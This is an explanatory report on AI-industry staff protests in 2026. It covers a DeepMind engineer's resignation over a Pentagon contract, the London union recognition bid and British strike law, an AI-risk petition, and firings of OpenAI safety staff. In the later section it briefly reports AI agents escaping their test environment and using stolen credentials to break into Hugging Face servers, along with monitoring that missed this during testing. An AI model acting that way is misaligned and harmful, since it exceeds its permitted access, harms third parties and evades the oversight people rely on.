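Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped work the day after the contract became public, combining sick leave with holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a personal sick-out. Sick-outs normally work because many people are absent at once. One engineer taking leave has almost no effect on a company, and Google did not change the contract.

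Liguori joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity through power grids. Her doubts began with Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. She resigned in October 2026 and urged colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human". By then her objections went well beyond the Pentagon. She wrote that she no longer believed the technology would benefit society overall, so better contract terms probably would not have kept her.

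Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left Google DeepMind earlier that month, made the narrower complaint to the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and little ability to see what it was doing. A contract with stronger controls might have met at least some of his concerns. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report, in which employees also said they were afraid to speak because their contracts restrict public criticism of the company. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

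One employee who stayed told the BBC that many people committed to DeepMind's original mission might leave and that people at the start of their careers could fill the jobs, in what "could be a changing of the guard." If that happened, Google would have a workforce that objects less, without having changed anything to satisfy the protesters.

### Why Google did not give way this time

Google had much more to lose by refusing the Pentagon in 2026 than by giving up Project Maven in 2018. Maven was worth $15 million to the company over 18 months, whereas Anthropic had just faced measures whose cost it estimated in the billions. A ban on business with military contractors would seriously threaten any large cloud company, since many of its customers also work for the Pentagon. Judge Lin had suspended such a ban against Anthropic a month before Google signed, but the D.C. Circuit had since left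 the other designation in force. Google's lawyers could not have known how either case would end.

Google's competitors also agreed to similar terms. OpenAI and xAI did so before Google, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had done so by early May. This made signing less embarrassing for Google, which had been the company in the headlines over Maven but in 2026 could say that it was doing what nearly everyone else in the industry had done. It did not make Google any easier to replace, because the Pentagon had other suppliers in 2018 too.

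The timing also helped management. Google could end its work on Maven by letting the contract expire, and staff had months to campaign before it decided. In April 2026 there was no upcoming renewal. Once Google had signed, giving in to staff would have meant withdrawing from a new agreement with a government that had just punished a supplier for refusing.

Staff were also in a weaker position after the layoffs and the closure of internal channels described by Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven. She added that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. These pressures explain the silence of ordinary software engineers better than that of leading AI researchers, whom competitors still want to hire. Many employees did not know about the contract, so undecided colleagues heard much less open argument than in 2018.

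A thousand signatures represented about half a percent of Google's roughly 187,000 employees, compared with just under 6 percent in 2018. This comparison slightly understates the later campaign's leverage, because many of its signatories were AI researchers, who are harder to replace than most staff. But no group of them is known to have refused a task that the contract depended on, unlike the nine engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018.

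It's impossible to say exactly how much each of these factors mattered. The government's threat was probably the most important, because even a petition as large as the one in 2018 would have had to outweigh it. That explains why Google signed, but not why it accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had won from the same officials eight weeks earlier.

### Why OpenAI's terms moved and Google's did not

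OpenAI faced the same threat from the same government, but its critics had found a specific gap that a sentence or two could narrow, so Altman could respond without giving up the contract. Google's staff wanted the company to refuse all classified work. That left management no obvious compromise to offer, although Google could still have asked for OpenAI's wording.

The Pentagon also needed OpenAI more in early March than it needed Google in late April. In March, the Pentagon had just ordered the removal of Claude and wanted a replacement. A public collapse of the OpenAI deal would have been awkward. By the time Google signed, the Pentagon had at least two other developers under contract. This may have left Google with less room to bargain, though nobody has published an account of those negotiations.

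Customer pressure was probably the biggest difference between OpenAI and Google. ChatGPT subscribers could quickly cancel and switch to Claude, whose maker had just refused the Pentagon. Google's contract attracted far less attention. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was counting on people having moved on after the anger at OpenAI. As at Facebook in 2020, employees seem to have had more influence when paying customers were complaining at the same time.

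OpenAI's case also shows the advantage of acting without a ballot. Altman announced the deal on a Friday and the new wording the following Monday. A union that needed even a week to organise a vote would have missed the negotiation.

### Should employees overrule an elected government?

The strongest argument against these protests is that, in a democracy, the people voters choose should decide how to defend the country, whether or not the contracts were wise. Congress can restrict those people, courts can stop them, and voters can remove them at the next election. Voters did not elect Anthropic's executives or the thousand Google employees who signed a letter, and cannot remove them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that such decisions belong to the president and the American people.

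This argument does not depend on trusting Hegseth or Trump. If engineers may block lawful defence work because they dislike it, engineers with different politics may do the same under the next government. They might refuse to help defend an ally, or to work for any administration they had voted against. Altman made a similar point in March when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power. Employees of a global company are also an odd group to hold such a veto, since many live outside the United States and cannot vote there. They also rarely know the classified facts on which a military decision depends.

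The argument grows stronger as the military relies more on AI. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so an army can't replace one of them as easily as it could a supplier of boots. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. If he is right, a commander might have had to wait for a private company's permission during an operation. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin had given too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but thinks a supplier of something so essential should not keep control over lawful military uses.

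That concession matters because the protesters mostly wanted companies to turn down business. Google's staff asked their employer not to sell, which would have left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Liguori and Kalinowski stopped working for companies whose decisions they opposed. It is hard to see how that overrules anyone, since a democratic government's right to decide what to buy doesn't entitle it to any particular person's labour.

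The OpenAI amendment raises even less difficulty, because officials of an elected government agreed to the new limit. Employees and customers influenced what OpenAI asked for, but they could not impose it on the Pentagon. Governments often accept conditions from suppliers, and the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years while giving the company a high-level security clearance.

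Defenders of the protests also argue that a use can be lawful without voters having approved it. Congress wrote most surveillance law before software could search and combine purchased data on millions of people, and it has never voted on whether the military should do so. An "any lawful use" clause therefore lets officials use a gap that legislators may not have intended. A supporter of the Pentagon can reply that Congress should fill the gap, and that engineers have no better claim to fill it than officials do. That is fair, but Congress is slow, and it can still act while a company refuses to sell.

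Another defence is that staff know how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from that knowledge and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. A manufacturer acts responsibly when it warns against using its product in conditions the product can't withstand. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where the dispute was partly about reliability, but less well for mass surveillance, where much of the objection is that AI might be too effective.

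The objection is hardest to answer when refusal is coordinated. One company's refusal leaves the government with alternatives, but the joint letter asked leading developers to refuse together. If they all had, the Pentagon might have had no comparable model to buy, and a few thousand people at most would have decided what the military could do with the technology. The signatories could reply that they asked for only two limits, which OpenAI's leaders said they shared, and that Congress could still have overridden the companies by passing a law. Such a law would have put the question to elected representatives, but until Congress acted, private employees rather than the government would have set the rules.

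## The union ballot at Google DeepMind

While colleagues signed letters against the Pentagon contract, some Google DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise a union, which would mean accepting that the union bargains for a defined group of employees. If they succeed, it will be the first recognised union at a company that builds the most advanced AI models. At the start of December 2026 they were still waiting for a ballot, which will decide only whether the union may negotiate for them. A strike would need a separate vote, and nobody has called one.

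### From letters to a union application

Before the union ballot, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported. They also wanted a new governance body and a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

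The union campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Within three months, about 300 London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which mainly represents postal and telecoms workers but has a branch for technology staff, and at least five had quit. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind UK Team Reportedly Seeks to Unionize*, which takes these figures from a Financial Times report, adds that staff were also unhappy about Project Nimbus.

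In spring 2026 the CWU's members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98 percent were in favour. The union dates the vote to May, but *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) puts it in April. Only members could vote, and the union announced neither the turnout nor how many members it had, so the result is weak evidence of what most staff wanted. If the 300 people of 2025 had all joined and voted, 98 percent would be 294, or less than a third of the group the union hoped to represent. Headlines reported that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) includes a company spokesperson's reply that there had been no such vote, which was true in the sense that the staff as a whole had not voted.

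On 5 May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, a large general union, asked Google to recognise them jointly and gave management ten working days to agree or to accept mediated talks. Google DeepMind refused on 19 May, the day of the deadline, but offered to continue discussions through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

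*Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026) reports that DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior executives to the first Acas meeting on 1 July. An employee read out a letter in which colleagues accused Google of closing or altering internal chat groups and preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. People with knowledge of the meeting said the HR representatives interrupted twice. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, called the meeting "a time-wasting exercise". DeepMind denied that the talks had stalled. It said the first step was to define whom the unions wanted to represent, and that the appropriate people had attended.

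More meetings followed without an agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on recognition disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, quotes the organisers' email to all UK staff: "we want a say in how AI is developed and deployed". The organisers expected a ballot in the coming months. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and those who did not. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, says the vote had not yet taken place on 1 December.

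### How many people the union would represent

Most reports put the group at about 1,000 people, but Steinhorn gives 1,200. The two figures may count different things. WIRED's 1,000 refers to staff in product-focused roles, whereas Steinhorn describes a 1,200-person office and says the union would negotiate for all of it. Rounding could also explain some of the difference, since the CWU said "over 1,000" in May. The Financial Times' older figure of 2,000 appears to cover all of DeepMind's UK staff.

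The exact number depends on the bargaining unit, the group of jobs that a recognised union negotiates for. If the two sides can't agree on it, the CAC decides. The CWU's technology branch is already in a dispute over whether to include managers in the unit for UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) gives a hearing date of 29 October, with a decision expected by 20 November. A similar dispute over whether to include DeepMind's research leads could delay its ballot by weeks.

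### A lifelong ban on criticism

The employees leading the campaign have stayed anonymous. Two of them told Steinhorn that they were partly inspired by a Serbian student movement with no named leaders. They also have reason to be careful because some of DeepMind's London staff signed employment contracts that forbid them from ever criticising Google.

Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October over Google's military work, drew attention to this non-disparagement clause. "In principle I'm not allowed to criticize Google for the duration of my life," she told the BBC in an interview excerpted by Slashdot. She spoke anyway because, in her view, talking about facts is not criticism. Other British employees then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report of 3 November. Dozens joined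 an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people".

Google has gradually made concessions. It said that it did not enforce the ban against former employees, and it removed the post-employment part from new hires' contracts. Existing staff had only an executive's assurance, so they asked for the same change to their contracts, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Steinhorn reported that by 1 December the company was looking to amend those as well.

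Under British law, such a clause is void where it would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, for example of a crime or a danger to health and safety. Disclosures to the press must meet extra conditions, and the law does not protect a general opinion that a lawful military contract is wrong. An engineer who wanted to say only that would still have had reason to worry about the clause.

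Steinhorn credits Liguori's publicity for the change in position. If Google amends the old contracts, staff will have gained something from one resignation and some press coverage before the union has bargained over anything. That would also fit the pattern of the 2018 walkout, when Google conceded most readily on its employees' own terms of employment.

### What the recognition ballot will decide

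To get a ballot, the unions must show the CAC that at least 10 percent of the bargaining unit are members. That is 100 to 120 people at DeepMind, so the 300 who came forward in 2025 would be more than enough if most of them joined. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the requirement to show at this stage that a majority would probably support recognition, as well as the rule that yes votes had to amount to 40 percent of the whole unit. The unions now need only more yes votes than no votes, though the organisers hope more than half of the office will take part.

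A recognition ballot and a strike ballot are easy to confuse, particularly when headlines refer to both as a union vote.

| | Recognition ballot | Strike ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the union bargain for this group? | Will members take industrial action in this dispute? |
| Voters | Everyone in the bargaining unit | Only the union members who would be asked to take action |
| Organiser | An independent person appointed by the CAC | The union, with an independent scrutineer |
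| Effect of a yes vote | The employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays | The union may call action after giving notice |

A British union can strike without recognition if it has members who will stop work, a dispute of a kind the law accepts and a valid ballot. An employer's refusal to recognise the union is itself a lawful reason to strike. Unrecognised unions can also make gains in other ways. Alphabet does not recognise the Alphabet Workers Union, which employees in the United States formed in 2021, but Khalili notes that the union has negotiated agreements for Google's contractors.

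The CWU could therefore ballot its DeepMind members on a strike now, but it has good reasons to wait. A poor turnout would show Google how little support the union had, just before the vote on recognition. If the unions lost that vote, they would normally have to wait three years before applying again for the same group.

The 2025 Act should help them reach undecided colleagues. Since 30 October 2026 unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and an employer that keeps refusing them entry risks fines of up to £500,000. On 2 November Google announced that it would let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, where it has more than 7,000 staff. Prospect is not part of the DeepMind application, but Stan reports that it also hopes to win recognition and a say in how Google rolls out AI.

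### The argument about pay, hours and holiday

When DeepMind turned the unions down in May, it described their request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). None of the unions' published demands concerned pay, hours or holiday. The organisers told Steinhorn that the company now argues staff may not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

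The company is right about what the law can force it to do. If the CAC orders recognition, Google will have to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, and it won't have to agree to anything. But those three subjects are a minimum, so Google could also discuss military contracts with a union and agree a procedure for ethical objections.

The organisers presumably know this, and hope that recognition will give them influence beyond the formal agenda. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that a union could restore the leverage staff had lost if it won a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board. The organisers of the 2018 walkout also asked for a board seat, but did not get one.

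A written agreement with the union might not bind Google, because in Britain a collective agreement is not legally binding unless the parties state in writing that it is. Without that statement, Google could probably drop a weapons pledge in the agreement almost as easily as it deleted the one on its website. A right to refuse projects would be stronger if Google wrote it into individual employment contracts, since each employee could then enforce it.

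### What British staff may strike over

The law on strikes is more favourable to DeepMind's staff than the law on bargaining. It protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the strike is part of a trade dispute. The dispute must be between workers and their own employer, and relate wholly or mainly to subjects listed in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. Besides pay, hours and holidays, the list includes physical working conditions, discipline, union recognition and workers' duties, but not objections to a customer or to a government's foreign policy.

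The union's action in *BBC v Hearn* (1977) was close to what DeepMind's staff might attempt. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse work on broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had refused. DeepMind's staff want an individual right of refusal, which is very nearly the term Denning described.

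Later judges were more sceptical. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union could not turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute by insisting that the employer add terms about it to employment contracts. Parliament also tightened the test that year by adding the words "wholly or mainly". In *Mercury v Scott-Garner* (1983), telephone engineers refused to connect a private competitor to British Telecom's network. Their union said that jobs were at risk, but the Court of Appeal thought the dispute was mainly about the union's opposition to the government's plans for the industry. The union had not relied on its job security agreement with the company, which damaged its case.

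A court would therefore ask whether staff really wanted a right of refusal or were using it as a pretext for a campaign against the Pentagon. The DeepMind organisers have asked for that right publicly since May 2026, which is some evidence that they want it. But Google's lawyers would point out that they also demanded an end to all use of Google's AI by two armed forces.

The four demands below appear in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The legal assessments are rough, because no British court has considered a strike over AI research.

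| Demand | Must Google bargain over it once it recognises the unions? | Could staff lawfully strike for it? |
|---|---|---|
| End the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military | No | Probably not |
| Restore the pledge not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools | No | Probably not |
| Create an independent ethics oversight body | No | Doubtful, though the case improves if the body would hear employees' own objections |
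| Let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds | No | Probably, because it concerns their duties |

British law links bargaining to the lawfulness of a strike less closely than US law does, so DeepMind could be right about bargaining and still face a lawful strike.

### Ballots, notice and sudden walkouts

A union planning a strike in Britain must notify the employer of the ballot at least seven days before voting opens. Members have traditionally voted by post, though the 2025 Act allows for the introduction of electronic voting. After a yes vote, the union must also give the employer notice of the strike. In February 2026 the Act cut this notice from fourteen days to ten and extended the period for which a successful ballot is valid from six months to twelve.

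It also provides for ending the rule that at least half of the members entitled to vote must do so. Ministers choose when that change takes effect, and they planned to introduce electronic voting first. A union that wanted to avoid a legal challenge would aim for half to vote in any case. With 300 members, that means 150 votes, and a majority of the votes must be in favour.

Strikers lose their pay and normally breach their employment contracts, but if their union has followed the procedure and called the strike lawfully, dismissing them for taking part is automatically unfair. This protection used to end after twelve weeks in most cases, but the 2025 Act removed the limit.

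Union members who walk out without their union's backing have hardly any protection against dismissal. While they are out, the employer can dismiss whichever of them it chooses without facing a claim for unfair dismissal. There are narrow exceptions, such as when the real reason for the dismissal was whistleblowing. Those dismissed after returning to work can bring an ordinary claim, but they would have to persuade a tribunal that dismissing them for walking out was unreasonable.

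In a sudden strike, a group with no union members has slightly more protection. Its members can bring a claim if the employer dismisses only some of them, or rehires only some within three months. An engineer at DeepMind who joins the CWU therefore gains protection in a voted strike and loses a little in a sudden one. Unlike the Baltimore machinists, who were protected without a union, strikers in Britain get most of their protection from the ballot.

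### Research strikes

In May, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering what they called research strikes, in which AI researchers stay employed but withhold work that would significantly improve core products such as Gemini. They could continue other work, perhaps including safety research.

Most strikes stop something that customers notice, but this one would leave Gemini running and slow work on its successor. The damage would appear gradually, as competitors moved ahead. Managers and organisers might both have trouble telling who was on strike, since a researcher can have an unproductive month for many reasons. The organisers might also struggle to show Google that the action was having any effect.

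British law treats withholding part of one's work as "action short of a strike", which requires the same ballot and notice as a full strike. The employer may refuse to accept partial work and withhold all pay, even from people who spend the day on other projects. A London ballot would not cover colleagues in California, so a research strike across DeepMind would have to satisfy the law in each country.

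No research strike is known to have happened. Liguori, who worked on the union campaign before resigning, told Steinhorn that developers could not afford a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

### From a contract to a research strike, by date

Suppose news of a new military contract leaks on Monday 11 January 2027, before Google has signed it. The CWU already has members on the relevant teams and an accurate list of their addresses. That day it asks Google for a right to refuse work on the contract, and Google says no. Every later step happens as fast as the law allows.

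| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | The contract leaks, Google rejects the demand and the union gives notice of a ballot |
| Tuesday 12 January | Staff could already walk out, without a vote |
| Thursday 14 January | Google signs, if it moves as quickly as it did in April 2026 |
| Monday 18 January | The union posts the voting papers |
| Monday 25 January | Voting closes, and the union announces the result and gives notice of action |
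| Thursday 4 February | The research strike begins |

Calling a strike by ballot takes 24 days, made up of a week for a postal vote and a total of seventeen days' compulsory notice before and after it. A real union would probably need longer, since a week is about the shortest reasonable time for a postal vote and a mistake in the paperwork can give the employer grounds for an injunction. Electronic voting could shorten the voting week but not the notice periods.

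The date for Google's signature comes from the Pentagon contract. News of the staff letter against classified work appeared on 27 April 2026, and the contract was public by the end of the month, at most three days later. A walkout on the morning after the leak could have come before the signature, but there was not enough time for a ballot.

That comparison is a little unfair to the ballot, because some staff, such as Alex Turner, had been opposing the deal for two months. A union that had started the process at the end of February could have begun a research strike before the end of March. But it would have had to persuade members to vote to strike over a contract that might never exist. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted at the time that Google wouldn't give in.

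Union members could also vote in advance, because the mandate from a successful ballot now lasts a year. They could approve action over a right of refusal when no particular contract was under discussion, provided they were already in dispute with Google about that right. If a contract then leaked on 11 January, the union would need to give only ten days' notice and could start action on 21 January. Google might still have signed a week earlier. But it could grant a right of refusal after signing without breaking its agreement with the Pentagon, whereas cancelling the contract would by then be much harder.

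## Resignations and petitions over catastrophic risk in 2026

The staff campaigning at Google DeepMind mostly object to particular customers. Many AI researchers also fear the technology itself, because they think it could escape human control and kill huge numbers of people. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a statement about losing control of AI, and a few resigned.

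Events that summer made the danger look less hypothetical. In July OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from their test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models within about a week of OpenAI's, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

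### A petition that employers could sign

The joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and its website later listed 1,171.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Governments and companies might need to buy time, but each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan explains, they wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone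 to slow down yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, along with his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it.

The 2026 signatories made no demands of their employers, unlike the employees who signed the Maven letter in 2018, who asked Google to give up a contract. They did not name a model, a release date or a level of risk at which a company should stop, and they did not threaten to do anything if the US government ignored them. OpenAI could endorse the statement and release a new model the same day without contradicting it. Managers could even use the signatories' argument about competition to defend carrying on, since it describes how hard it is for one company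 to slow down alone.

The petition can still be useful. If the danger comes from a race, a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a competitor, and governments are better placed to bind all of them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. He made this request to employers in a personal comment, and it is not in the text that everyone signed.

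Support from senior leaders also made signing safe, which probably raised the number of signatures. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would defy a manager over a release.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

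Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no competitor would behave as responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake.

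Coxon set no conditions for staying and was leaving the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that his main request was for other staff to rethink their work. His resignation would have become a collective exit if many colleagues had followed him, but there are no reports of a group doing so.

Two senior colleagues supported him publicly but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers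 carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled more easily than it can dismiss the head of its own alignment research. But Hubinger and Marks confirmed only part of what Coxon had said. They agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to prevent it reliably. A person can believe this and still think Anthropic should keep building AI, and Hubinger and Marks both kept working there.

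Nolan reported that executives at both companies denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, saying that more powerful models also seemed better at following users' intentions most of the time. But a more powerful model can do more damage when it doesn't follow them. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to the safety concerns in general, which included the Hugging Face break-in.

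### David Robinson's comparison with nuclear power

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort, but thought that a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take enough care.

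Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. Constantin (2026) summarises this in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

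The reply covers some of the backup Robinson asked for but does not address speed. He wanted OpenAI to change how it plans everything it does, which is much harder for a company to grant, or for outsiders to verify, than ending a contract. He had also already left, so he had nothing further to withhold.

### What changed at the companies

Researchers and other employees at OpenAI believe they helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. A spokesperson agreed that the company has a lot of internal debate, but said that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology.

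The employees have reason to overstate their part in this, and OpenAI has reason to understate it. The employees' version gets some support from a source close to the Trump administration, who complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company. But executives were also adapting to a growing political backlash against AI, and a company that expects regulation anyway would rather help write it.

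Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry. Staff pressure is a plausible cause, since some researchers had openly criticised the group. The same backlash may have influenced him too.

The most sought-after researchers have considerable leverage, because companies have offered them pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. So far, though, the clearest results are a cancelled donation and support for some bills. Neither is a deployment decision, although a law requiring independent audits could affect deployment later.

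The evidence that staff delayed any work on a model is much weaker. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, partly in response to employees' concerns. She mentioned the July statement, which she said had more than 1,300 signatures. But the signatories had not asked for a pause, and the companies had an obvious reason of their own to stop and investigate. PBS News reported that both had already announced pauses in some of their evaluations when they disclosed the incidents. Whatever OpenAI had paused, on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Staff may have made the pauses longer or easier to order, but the incidents would probably have led to similar pauses without them.

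OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that it did so because the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, and Constantin reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Employees presumably ran those tests as part of their jobs, so the company was not giving in to a protest when it acted on the results.

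Staff had less success months before the Hugging Face break-in, when two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats gave this account, citing the New York Times. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors and said they flagged the break-in more than thirty hours ahead. If so, better monitoring might have prevented it, though in the replay OpenAI knew what it was looking for. The two employees seem to have been right about a specific danger and told the people who could act on it, but executives could still overrule them without immediate consequences.

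According to the same House letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by the end of October. The lawmakers wanted the company to maintain the pause until independent oversight existed. The pause followed months of security incidents, so it can't be credited to staff without separate evidence.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI and that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang, a programme manager, had coined the word "pacing" for the kind of slowdown the July statement was about.

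All three had been outspoken. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later.

The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not publish details. On 8 October the three released a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each gave a separate explanation on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR reported them.

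| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

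Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only verbally and without examples. Balesni called the official grounds a pretext and believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about the company's latest Astra model to The Information, which had published an article about them on 1 September.

According to reports later in the month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt that were set to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI may be unable to show that the deleted messages contained secrets, and the researchers can't use them to show that they didn't. The setting doesn't prove bad intent, since people who discuss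 sensitive work commonly use it to guard against hackers.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may discover a real breach of its rules and punish it more harshly because the employee has been a nuisance. It would help to know whether OpenAI has fired people who committed similar breaches but had not criticised it. The House Democrats asked a related question, whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

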